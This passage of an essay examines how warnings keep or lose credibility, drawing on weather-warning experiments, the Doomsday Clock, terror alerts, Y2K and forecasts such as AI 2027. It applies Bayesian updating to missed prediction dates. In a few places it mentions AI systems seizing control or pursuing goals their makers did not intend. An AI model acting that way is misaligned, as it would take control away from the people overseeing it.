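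Students played the manager of a road company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted cost $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing, as it did on 18 of the nights. The cost-loss ratio was therefore 20%. A computer advised students when to salt, and LeClerc varied the chance of freezing at which it recommended salting. Half of the students with advice also saw the forecast chance of freezing. The table covers the students LeClerc analyzed, and its costs are averages calculated from the forecast chances rather than from whether it actually froze.

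| Computer advises salting at a chance of | Warnings | False alarms | Missed freezes | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who got the most false alarms did worst, and with advice alone they did no better than a group with no advice. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% removed 11 false alarms and added 4 missed freezes, but made no statistically significant difference to the students' decisions, their trust in the forecasts or how closely they followed the advice. Showing them the probability helped much more. At the 20% threshold, it cut their average cost by $59 a night, almost half of the gap between their cost with advice alone and the $920 they would have spent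 if they had used the advice perfectly. Students who saw the probability also followed the advice more closely, and may have trusted the forecasts slightly more.

Probabilities may help because they let people judge a warning by something other than whether the event happened. If the forecast gave a 25% chance of freezing, a mild night doesn't show that the forecaster was wrong. Listeners don't always accept this. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a story on the Effective Altruism Forum, the villagers find no wolf and decide that the boy's probabilities were wrong. LeClerc's students had an advantage over the villagers because they saw the results of 60 forecasts in one session.

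The experiment varied the false-alarm ratio only from 53% to 68%, so LeClerc could not test what happens when a forecaster eliminates most false alarms. The stakes were also only a few dollars. In his related experiments, plain advice was useful in one situation, when the chance of freezing was low but still high enough to make salting worthwhile. People may treat a small probability as zero, so a warning about an unlikely catastrophe probably needs both the probability and a recommendation.

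### When the audience stops complying

Meteorologists have added alarm fatigue to the cost-loss model. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) begins by working out the costs in the fable. Answering an alarm costs the village $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour. Losing three sheep at $200 each would cost $600. The cost-loss ratio is therefore 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a wolf, even though most of his alarms may then be false. On this view, the villagers were at fault for giving up on a warning system that was working properly.

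But the boy has to warn the villagers he has. Let *q* be the compliance rate, the chance that people act when they hear a warning. If the chance of a wolf is *p*, the average cost on a day with a warning is

**cost = *qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL***

where *C* is the cost of responding and *L* is the loss if a wolf comes and nobody responds. If *q* stays the same however often the boy shouts, his best threshold is still *C*/*L*. The answer changes if false alarms reduce *q*.

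In their simplest case, Roulston and Smith assume that every forecast from 0% to 100% is equally common and that compliance equals the warning threshold, *w*. People who hear a warning at every 10% chance comply 10% of the time, and people who hear one only at 80% comply 80% of the time. The average cost, as a share of the possible loss, is then

**½ + *w* × [*c*(1 − *w*) − (1 − *w*²)/2]**

where *c* is the cost-loss ratio. The half is the average loss with no warnings at all. Inside the square brackets are the cost of responding to every warning and the loss that those responses would avert, and the *w* in front reduces both because only some people comply. The cost is lowest when

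***w* = [2*c* + √(4*c*² − 6*c* + 3)] / 3**

For the boy, whose ratio is 0.1, this gives a threshold of about 59% instead of 10%. The costs below come from the same formula, with a possible loss of 100.

| Warn when the chance is above | Share of warnings that are false | Average cost if everyone complies | Average cost if compliance equals the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 9.5 | 46.0 |
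| 30% | 35% | 11.5 | 38.5 |
| 59% | 20.5% | 21.5 | 33.2 |
| 80% | 10% | 34.0 | 37.2 |

If everyone complies, the boy should warn early. If compliance depends on the warning threshold, early warnings do almost no good because nobody listens, and very late ones miss too many wolves. Even at the best threshold, the village loses more than three times as much as it would if people always complied.

Roulston and Smith then allow for more patient audiences by setting *q* = *w*^λ, where λ measures how strongly people react to false alarms. At λ = 0 everyone always complies. In one case, with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 and λ of about 0.2, the best threshold is about 30%. Compared with a 1% threshold, it increases compliance from 40% to 79% and cuts the average cost by about half. Adjusting the threshold saves less than 5% when the event is rare and the audience is very intolerant, because people then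 respond only to near-certain forecasts, which forecasters can rarely make.

An alarm that is always on has a threshold of zero, so in this model compliance is also zero for any audience that minds false alarms at all. Real people are more forgiving than the model implies. LeClerc's students kept using advice that was wrong two times out of three, and most Ukrainians' response to alerts weakened without disappearing. So the 59% figure is not a guide to when to warn the public about AI, especially since nobody has measured λ for that audience. A threshold that high would also mean keeping quiet about a 50% chance of disaster. Roulston and Smith prefer that forecasters publish probabilities, so that forecasters don't have to guess how patient their listeners are or what precautions would cost them.

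The US National Weather Service seems to have moved towards issuing fewer tornado warnings. Lim and colleagues report that since 2012 its false-alarm ratio has fallen, but so have the share of tornadoes it detects and the notice it gives. Simmons and Sutter's original results implied that such a trade-off would save few lives on balance, because longer notice and fewer false alarms had similar effects. Kevin Simmons nevertheless saw merit in cutting false alarms when he spoke to the Christian Science Monitor for *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

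### The colour-coded terrorism alert

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the United States introduced a nationwide alarm called the Homeland Security Advisory System. It had five levels: green for a low risk of terrorism, then blue, yellow, orange and red. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle level, in nine years. Officials raised it to orange several times in the early years, and from August 2006 they kept the level for air travel at orange or above until the system ended.

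In practice, the public saw only two of the five colours and learned little from either. When a traveller heard at an airport in 2010 that the threat level was orange, it had been orange for more than three years, and there was nothing in particular to do about it. Officials also had little reason to lower the level, because they would be blamed if an attack followed, while few people would complain if they left it at orange and nothing happened.

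In 2009 Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, appointed a task force to review the system. Its members thought the alerts worked fairly well for police forces and other institutions, which had plans for each level, but badly for the public. They found indifference at best and, at worst, a "disturbing lack of public confidence". They wanted alerts to describe the threat more specifically, reach only the people and places concerned, and tell them what to do. They also wanted officials to lower a raised level unless evidence justified keeping it.

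The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the colours in April 2011. Each of its alerts describes a threat and has an expiry date, so officials who want an alert to continue have to issue a new one. Britain's Ten Year Rule lacked this check because it renewed itself. Expiry dates don't guarantee that alerts will end. From January 2021 to November 2023, the department issued bulletins about a heightened threat with hardly a gap between them. But it had to give reasons in each new bulletin, which it had never done on the orange signs at airports.

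### A clock close to midnight

The Doomsday Clock has been near the end of its scale for even longer. Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had worked on the first atomic weapons founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. The magazine introduced the Clock on a cover in 1947, with midnight standing for catastrophe. The artist who drew it, Martyl Langsdorf, put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because she thought they looked good there. The magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided when to move them until his death in 1973.

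Today the magazine's Science and Security Board sets the Clock every year, in consultation with a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). The board members agree on a setting by discussing the past year's events, without using a formula. On 27 January 2026 they moved the hands from 89 to 85 seconds, closer to midnight than ever. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, and AI and disinformation among the reasons.

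| Year | Time to midnight | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First appearance |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | The United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | They had signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | The Cold War had ended |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear tensions had risen, especially over North Korea |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Arms control had weakened further |
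| 2023 | 90 seconds | Russia had invaded Ukraine |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Several threats had worsened |

Between 1947 and 1953, the Doomsday Clock moved five minutes closer to midnight. It can't move that far forward now, because less than a minute and a half is left. The board has made room for smaller moves by switching from minutes to seconds, a change that Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026) describes. But all the settings since 2018 fall within 35 seconds, about 4% of the Clock's historical range, and the 2026 move was four seconds.

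The board could go on like this indefinitely by taking off a small fraction of the remaining time each year, but the public would find the changes harder and harder to notice. A larger move would be easier to notice, but would use up room that the board might need later. In 1953 the hands moved from three minutes to two, a cut of a third. The same cut today would leave 57 seconds, and two more would leave 25. The board has plenty of room to move the hands back in response to good news.

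Defenders reply that the Clock describes how dangerous the world is and does not predict a date. The Bulletin has compared its work to a doctor's diagnosis. A patient can be in critical condition for months, and a doctor who reports this every day is not being alarmist. Similarly, the Clock could stay at 85 seconds to midnight for decades and still be right every year.

Probability theory supports part of this defence. If the yearly chance of nuclear war is constant, the clock's hands should stay where they are, and years of peace are only weak evidence that the danger was small. If the chance had been 1% a year since 1947, the world would have had a 45% chance of avoiding nuclear war for the 79 years to 2026. The peace is strong evidence only against much higher estimates, such as 10% a year, which would make the chance of 79 peaceful years about 1 in 4,000.

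Unlike a doctor's chart, the Doomsday Clock expresses danger as time left until midnight, and even sympathetic reporters disagree about what its minutes mean. UChicago News describes the setting as how much time humanity has left to avert a global catastrophe, whereas The Daily Beast's *Doomsday Clock Inches Closer to Midnight Than Ever Before* (2026) explains that midnight doesn't predict an apocalypse. A reader who takes the first description literally will think the Clock has been wrong for most of its history.

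The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that the Clock's settings are inconsistent. It stood at seven minutes to midnight during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the world probably came closer to nuclear war than at any other time, and at five minutes in the much calmer year of 2007. The Bulletin says that the crisis was over before anyone could move the hands, and that the Clock tracks lasting changes in danger rather than single events. That is a fair answer about 1962, but it also means that the Clock can't serve as an alarm in an emergency.

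Others object to the mixture of threats. The climate scientist Michael Mann has called the Clock an imperfect metaphor because it combines risks that develop over very different periods, though he still values it as a yearly reminder. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks then at Oxford, argued that combining so many threats in one symbol can paralyse people, and that they deal better with smaller problems, such as preventing the accidental detonation of a nuclear weapon. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2026 statement discusses AI at length, alongside nuclear weapons and other dangers, but the Clock doesn't show how much of that year's four-second change was due to AI, or whether progress on one threat offset a setback on another.

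Published probabilities for nuclear war avoid some of these problems. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute asked nuclear experts and people with excellent general forecasting records how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than ten million people by 2045. The experts' median was 4.5% and the forecasters' was 1%. Spread evenly over the period, these come to about 0.2% and 0.05% a year. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, has put the risk of nuclear war at roughly 1% a year.

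These estimates differ by a factor of twenty, and nobody can check them against a record of past nuclear wars. But each gives the probability of a specific event over a specific period, so people can dispute the estimates and use them to make decisions. For example, a yearly precaution that costs a thousandth of the loss it would avert is worth buying on the experts' estimate but not on the forecasters'. The Clock's setting of 85 seconds doesn't help anyone decide whether to buy it. The Clock is better at getting attention, and newspapers around the world report each new setting in January.

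It is much less clear whether that attention changes anything. In a 1986 paper, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, the economist Joel Slemrod compared the Clock's settings with American saving and found that people saved less when the hands were closer to midnight. He used the Clock to measure how afraid people already were, so his result doesn't show that moving the hands affects anyone. Testing that would require an experiment like LeClerc's, comparing people who had seen a new setting with similar people who hadn't. The tornado and hurricane studies can't answer the question, because they concern warnings that give a clear instruction and prove right or wrong within hours. The Clock does neither, so its audience may never see a setting as a false alarm, but may still get used to the warnings.

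IMD, a business school in Switzerland, launched the AI Safety Clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight. Midnight represents the arrival of artificial general intelligence that nobody controls. A year later the school had moved the clock to 20 minutes to midnight. Like the Doomsday Clock, it gives no probability or date, but if it kept moving nine minutes a year, it would reach midnight around the end of 2027.

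## Credibility after a predicted date passes

A passing date can't prove the Doomsday Clock wrong, because the Clock never names one. *AI 2027* has a year in its title, and that year is less than a month away. If 2027 ends without superhuman AI, many people will say that its authors failed. How much trust they should lose depends on what they predicted, which news reports have often got wrong.

### How a probability becomes a deadline

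Kokotajlo and colleagues set "AI 2027" in the year they thought most likely, though their median estimates were later, and their introduction describes the story as one of many possible futures. Kokotajlo has since said that the team held a survey to choose the title, and that his own first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like". In hindsight, he thinks only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better than "AI 2027".

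Kokotajlo and colleagues report that almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. They stressed their uncertainty in several places in the original text, but added their note about the medians only in November 2025, nearly eight months after publication.

In January 2026 several news outlets reported that the authors had changed their forecasts. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian story, called *AI 2027* a scenario but opened by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), in the business magazine Inc., said he had predicted that the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, and one of the two endings is hopeful.

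Scholars have made a similar mistake. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, groups the scenario with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and reads both as claiming that superintelligent AI will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. The scenario's opening sentence is confident about the next decade, but it predicts only that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact than the Industrial Revolution.

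The forecast began as a probability distribution, was reduced to a single year, became a scenario built around that year, and was then read as a firm prediction. After that, any revision looked like a retreat. The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Daily Mirror and Inc. had all implied that its authors were confident about 2027. The Guardian and the Daily Mirror also attributed to Kokotajlo a new date that the project's website had calculated from Lifland's settings. To their readers, he therefore appeared to have abandoned 2027, a date he had never been sure of.

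The AI 2027 team deserves some of the blame. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has said that the title gave up credibility in 2027 for short-term attention, to the detriment of more cooperative people. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected before publication. Others argue that a title without a year would have attracted fewer readers, and that if AI is plainly transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody will mind a small error in the date. If AI still looks like an ordinary technology, they say, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped. But a later year would have helped a good deal if AI has become much more powerful by the end of 2027 and companies still need their human researchers, a case this defense leaves out.

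In the Forethought essay, Ord warns that when a named year passes without incident, people may write off everyone who mentioned it and their wider community. He expects some of this in 2027. He thinks most people hear a named year as the point when they may start complaining, even if academics hope they will hear it as a median. He adds that by 2035, people who work on catastrophic risks from AI could have lost much of their influence because so many years had passed without the effects they talked about. He would like them to be less willing to say things now that would discredit them if AI takes a long time.

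### How far trust should fall

Credibility loss, meaning lower belief in a source after the events it warned of did not happen, is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a source gives an event a 20% chance of happening in some period and a sceptic gives it 2%. If the event doesn't happen, the source had given that outcome 80% and the sceptic had given it 98%. A listener should multiply the odds in favour of the source by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. In general,

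**new odds = old odds × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *k*)**

where *s* is the source's probability for the event and *k* is the sceptic's. Someone who began by finding the two equally believable would go from 50% trust in the source to 45%. Five independent quiet periods multiply the odds by 0.82 five times, which comes to about 0.36 and leaves 27% trust.

The table starts from equal trust each time and keeps the sceptic at 2%.

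| Chance the source gave | Odds multiplied by, after one quiet period | Trust after one quiet period | Trust after five | Trust if the event happens in the first period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.97 | 49% | 46% | 71% |
| 20% | 0.82 | 45% | 27% | 91% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 34% | 3% | 96% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 5% | almost 0% | 98% |

One miss reduces trust in a source that was 95% sure as much as about fifteen misses reduce trust in a source that said 20%. If the event happens, the odds in favor of the 20% source rise tenfold, and it would take eleven periods without the event to undo that gain.

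Five missed forecasts count as five separate pieces of evidence only if they are independent. If someone makes five forecasts on the same day, all based on one assumption about how fast AI improves, they may all fail together. If they were certain to fail together, the five misses should count as one, and the odds fall to 0.82 of their old value instead of 0.36. A missed forecast that five newspapers repeated also counts as one miss.

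When a predicted date passes, a forecaster can lose far more trust if their confidence was misreported. In early 2026 Kokotajlo gave expert-level AI a 27% chance of arriving by 2028. If it doesn't arrive by then, a reader who knew this figure should multiply the odds favouring him over a sceptic by 0.74, while a reader who believed the headlines and thought Kokotajlo was 95% sure would multiply them by 0.05.

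*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a forecaster known for longer timelines. They disagreed mainly about the chance that AI would speed up its own development and become more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put this at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. If Kokotajlo's figure is 60%, a reader who initially trusted them equally should give 33% weight to his view and 67% to Erdil's if this doesn't happen by then, or 75% to his and 25% to Erdil's if it does. Both agree that the gap between their probabilities is not huge, and that either figure is high enough for the world to need a serious plan.

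The calculation is harder when nobody knows what probability the source meant. If Anthropic meant 50% when it predicted powerful AI by early 2027, a miss should roughly halve its odds against the sceptic. If it meant 10%, those odds should fall by only 8%. Redwood Research expected in late 2025 that events would clearly falsify the prediction by mid-2027. Anthropic's supporters could still reply that the company had said only "possibly". A source that can decide afterwards what probability it meant should also get less credit when its predictions come true.

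People are already naming new dates in the near future. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in November 2026 that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. Listeners who remember this as "takeover within a year" will think he was wrong if there has been no takeover by November 2027, however likely he thought it was.

Some advocates still prefer to sound certain because they think that cautious language rarely leads to urgent political action, and that only technical people will punish overconfidence. They may be right about politics in the short run. But if they say 95% when they believe 20%, one failed prediction should hurt their credibility about as much as fourteen independent failures in a row would have at 20%.

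### Ninety-nine false alarms

Katja Grace, who has surveyed thousands of AI researchers about the future, thinks people are far too afraid of raising false alarms. The boy in the fable lied about the wolf, but today people say someone "cried wolf" if they openly worried about something that turned out fine.

Grace's argument compares the harm from a wolf attack with the harm from answering alarms. If an attack does a village a hundred times as much harm as answering an alarm, the villagers should accept up to 99 false alarms for each attack they stop, because answering all hundred alarms does no more harm than one attack. This is the cost-loss rule with a ratio of 0.01. Most warnings of this kind should turn out to be false, even if the person giving them is right about the danger.

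People have asked Grace whether AI safety advocates cried wolf about some earlier GPT model. She was tempted to say that nobody had, but she thinks this would mean accepting that a single false alarm is shameful. If everyone believes that, people who see a real risk will keep quiet until it is undeniable, which may be too late.

She also admits that people could use her argument to excuse any number of bad warnings, because someone who only ever claims a small chance can always say that a quiet year fits that claim. She proposes recording people's predictions and scoring them. Lifland and Kokotajlo have done this for *AI 2027*, which contains many predictions that people could check long before superhuman AI exists. When they first graded it, they found that if progress continued at the same rate, the scenario's year of rapid change would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. A reader of that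 estimate could tell in 2028 whether the scenario was merely late or had gone wrong.

One reply to Grace is that the people who must respond may weigh the trade-off differently. Suppose a wolf attack would be a hundred times as bad for the shepherd as the trouble of raising an alarm. For his neighbours, who own fewer sheep, it would be only ten times as bad as the trouble of coming to help. When the chance of a wolf is 5%, the shepherd should shout, but the neighbours should stay at home because responding is worthwhile for them only when the chance is above 10%. If he keeps shouting at 5%, they will reasonably stop coming, and he will have no help when a wolf does attack.

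Officials can agree with a researcher about the probability of a danger from AI and still reasonably decline to act on the researcher's warning. The researcher risks some embarrassment by publishing it, but a government that acts on it may have to stop a company from releasing a product worth billions. Officials may also think less is at stake, for example if they care less than the researcher about people who will live centuries from now.

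Other people think honesty is enough. If a shepherd always reports his true beliefs about wolves, his neighbours can learn how often he is right and discount his warnings accordingly. This works because wolves come often enough for him to build up a record, but for an event that happens at most once, the record has to come from smaller predictions made along the way.

Even honest warnings should lose some trust when nothing happens. Suppose the shepherd gives a 1% chance of a wolf each night and a neighbour insists that there are no wolves at all. After 99 quiet nights, the odds that the shepherd is right rather than the neighbour should fall to about 0.37 times their starting value, about the same drop as after five quiet periods with a predicted 20% chance each. Grace's argument shows that the shepherd was right to raise those 99 alarms if his estimate was sound, but not that his neighbours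 should still believe the estimate as firmly as they did at the start.

### When a warning prevents the disaster

When people respond well to a warning and prevent a disaster, anyone who wasn't following closely will see a false alarm. The best-known example is the Y2K bug. Many computers stored years as two digits, so experts feared that banks, hospitals and power grids would fail on 1 January 2000. Programmers worked on the problem for more than a decade, and governments spent billions. A United Nations centre tracked each country's readiness, and the United States and Russia cooperated to keep a computer error from leading to a nuclear launch. Very little went wrong. Many people now remember Y2K as a panic, and commentators have asked whether fear of AI is another one.

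Anyone judging a source's credibility after a quiet period has to allow for any precautions taken. Suppose the source gives a disaster a 20% chance if nobody acts, a sceptic gives it 2%, and precautions then halve the danger. The source should now expect a 10% chance and the sceptic 1%, so a quiet period multiplies the odds that the source was right rather than the sceptic by 0.90/0.99, or 0.91, instead of the 0.82 that would apply without precautions. If the precautions remove nearly all of the danger, both expect a quiet period, so it is almost no evidence of who was right.

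Forecasters can excuse any missed date by saying that their warning worked. Listeners can guard against this by asking what precautions people took and whether those could have made the difference. Y2K passes this test because programmers repaired the software. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so readers would have to check whether one took place. If none did, the project can't claim that its warning delayed superhuman AI.

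Y2K is also a poor guide to AI because engineers knew how to fix the bug, and by late 1999 governments were fairly confident that they had. Nobody has a comparable fix for an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in late 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo argued that people had feared everything from trains to electricity would end the world. The journalist Kevin Roose said on the same panel that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended.

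An AI safety advocate then looked for evidence of both claims. He or she found that Victorian doctors had worried that train journeys drove passengers mad, and that New Yorkers had protested about deadly overhead wires, but found nobody credible who thought either technology would end the world. When a man sued in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider from creating a black hole, physicists agreed that the machine was safe. Many AI experts, by contrast, are themselves warning that AI could end the world.

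To check Roose's claim, the advocate asked on Twitter for examples of a specific prediction of catastrophe whose date had already passed. Nobody produced one that met this standard. The 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models gave no date for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, said that year that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong before 2043. OpenAI did delay the full release of GPT-2 in 2019, but it was worried about misinformation and other misuse, not extinction.

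This is weak evidence, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them probably shared the advocate's views. The advocate also found some embarrassments, including a 2023 report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, that proposed strict rules for a class of models that included some already in public use. People who remember the proposal may mistake it for a prediction of catastrophe, though the two are different. The advocate would accept the charge of crying wolf if AI able to disempower humanity has not appeared by the mid-2030s.

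Some officials dismissed warnings of imminent AGI before any of the most prominent predicted dates had passed. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan said that events had "effectively proven wrong" the idea of imminent AGI. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the opening of an article for MIT Technology Review, quotes both remarks and Kokotajlo's description of them as "deranged and/or dishonest". Most of the 20 people interviewed for the article, all of whom study or advocate AI safety, said that their timelines had lengthened slightly in the past year, which relieved some of them. Advocates thus lost credibility with some of the people in power because of one disappointing product, more than two years before the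 end of the year named in *AI 2027*.

In the same article, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote a book on controlling AI, replied that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner said that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, many people should be working on the problem. This is a fair answer for Russell and Toner, because one year without AGI is only weak evidence against a danger that might come at any time in 30 years.

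This answer is less complete for the movement as a whole, because near dates have brought the movement much of its attention. An undated warning also gives listeners little reason to start believing it if no year could ever count against it. Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to give timelines. His admirers see this as honesty about what he doesn't know, while his critics see it as a way to avoid being proved wrong.

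The argument resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, put the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% or more. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that both men are sincere but thinks Hubinger's number has no basis. He wants journalists to ask how people arrive at such figures, and politicians to deal with fraud, deepfakes and other harms that AI already causes.

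Ball is right that the figures have little evidence behind them, and Hinton agrees. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of the chance of doom from 10–20% for Hinton to 99.99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and quotes Hinton as saying that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess". Years without a catastrophe will hardly help to show which estimate is right. If Hubinger's estimate is 10% and a sceptic's is 1%, ten years without extinction should lower the odds favouring Hubinger by only 9%. But even a guess can matter to a decision, since a precaution against extinction might be worth taking whether the chance is 10% or 1%.

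Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. Saying that a technology could wipe out civilisation implies that it is powerful enough for routine work such as handling customers' email. He is replying to Coxon, who had insisted that the danger was not a marketing stunt. Serazio also notes that the alarm of 2026 closely resembles that of the 2023 letter, and that a lot of money has gone into AI in between. This commercial interest is a good reason to trust a company's warnings less from the start, but a weaker reason to distrust Coxon, who gave up his job.

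In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, argues that claims of imminent AGI have done harm even before any predicted date passes. He says they made AI companies far more powerful than they deserve to be and drowned out calmer predictions. He still wants much more work on AI safety, and says that even 10 to 20 years would not be a lot of time. He therefore disagrees with people like Kokotajlo mostly about when AGI will arrive and the side effects of predicting that it is close.

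### The predictions people can already score

According to a subheading on Ball's article, most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. But when Todd scored predictions about what AI would be able to do over the 18 months to October 2026, only company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly. The general public and forecasters with excellent records on world events underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

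| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, again well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
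| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (forecasters with excellent records) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd himself had given the last of these a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace. It was too cautious about how much the largest AI company would earn, predicting $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

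The choice of period matters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters had overestimated progress in 2025, but found little reason for them as a group to change their views much. Todd's period also includes most of 2026, when AI improved faster. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

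These scores are good evidence against Sacks and Krishnan, who treated people with short timelines as discredited. They are much weaker evidence about danger, because no benchmark measures whether AI will try to seize control, and a forecaster can be wrong about that while being right about how fast AI improves. If a forecast of superhuman AI in 2027 fails, the scores don't make it correct, but they give a listener a reason to think the forecaster was too early by a year or two rather than by fifty.

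### What keeps people listening

A movement can stay credible for decades even if the disaster it warns about does not happen. Campaigners have warned of nuclear war since at least the 1960s, and governments and newspapers still take them seriously. Climate campaigners have held most of the mainstream media's attention since the 1990s, although the worst outcomes some of them described, such as hundreds of millions of deaths, have not happened.

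The nuclear and climate movements had advantages that a forecast of superhuman AI lacks. Nuclear weapons exist and have come close to use several times, so people can see that the danger is real even in a quiet year. The climate has warmed measurably in the meantime. These examples are also easy to remember because the movements survived. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on population and scarce resources, is now a standard example of a warning that failed, fairly or not. A fair test would start with a list of warnings drawn up before anyone knew which ones people would keep believing.

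Credibility can also survive for worse reasons. Opponents of repealing the United States' net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others, made specific and alarming predictions that mostly failed, yet they seem to have lost little credibility. People who agree with a movement's politics may not check whether its predictions came true.

In 2023, many leading scientists and company heads signed statements about the risk of extinction from AI. Some people who shared their concern feared the publicity had come too early. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, they reasoned, the excitement would look silly by 2028, perhaps just as the danger was becoming acute. They wanted advocates to say openly that dangerous AI might be decades away. Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so nobody would think the warnings were baseless.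 A third group expected useful, well-behaved products to convince the public that AI was harmless. Three years later, the second view has held up best, since Coxon's resignation made headlines around the world.

Public attention to AI is hard to measure. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would become a bigger concern for the public. When Lifland and colleagues checked this in August 2026, the survey they had chosen showed no rise, and they called the prediction their biggest error. They suspect they picked the wrong survey, because AI seems to them much more prominent than it was a year earlier. Trust is different from attention, and measuring it would require other questions, such as whether people who heard a warning in 2025 believe the same source more or less in 2028.

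## Recession warnings that are renewed every year

Unlike the arrival of advanced AI, recessions (periods when a country's economy shrinks) happen every few years, so economists have decades of old forecasts to check. Economists also joke about people who warn too often. In *Newsweek* in September 1966, the American economist Paul Samuelson wrote that "Wall Street indexes predicted nine out of the last five recessions". O'Toole (2017), in *stock market saying?*, traces the line to a column called "Science and Stocks".

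In Samuelson's example, the stock market gave nine warnings, of which four were false alarms, and missed none of the five recessions. That is a fairly good record, since only about one in four US tornado warnings is right. Any business with a cost-loss ratio below 5/9, or 56%, would have gained by acting on all nine warnings.

### Scoring a warning that never changes

The United States has had twelve recessions since the Second World War, one every 64 months on average, according to *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. An economist who predicts every January that a recession will start that year will be right about once every five years and will never miss one. When she is right, she may well appear on television as someone who predicted the recession.

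A forecaster who warns of a recession every year tells her listeners nothing about this year, because she would have said the same in any other. If a recession starts every 64 months on average, the chance that one starts in a given year is about 17%, and her warning gives them no reason to change that estimate.

The Brier score measures this. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so 0 is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. The table applies it to 1,306 yearly growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014, which An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) collected in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* They count any year in which output fell as a recession, and found 153. The consensus is the average of private forecasters' growth figures. Here a forecast of falling output counts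 as a 100% chance of recession and any other forecast as 0%.

| Forecast | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct "no recession" | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
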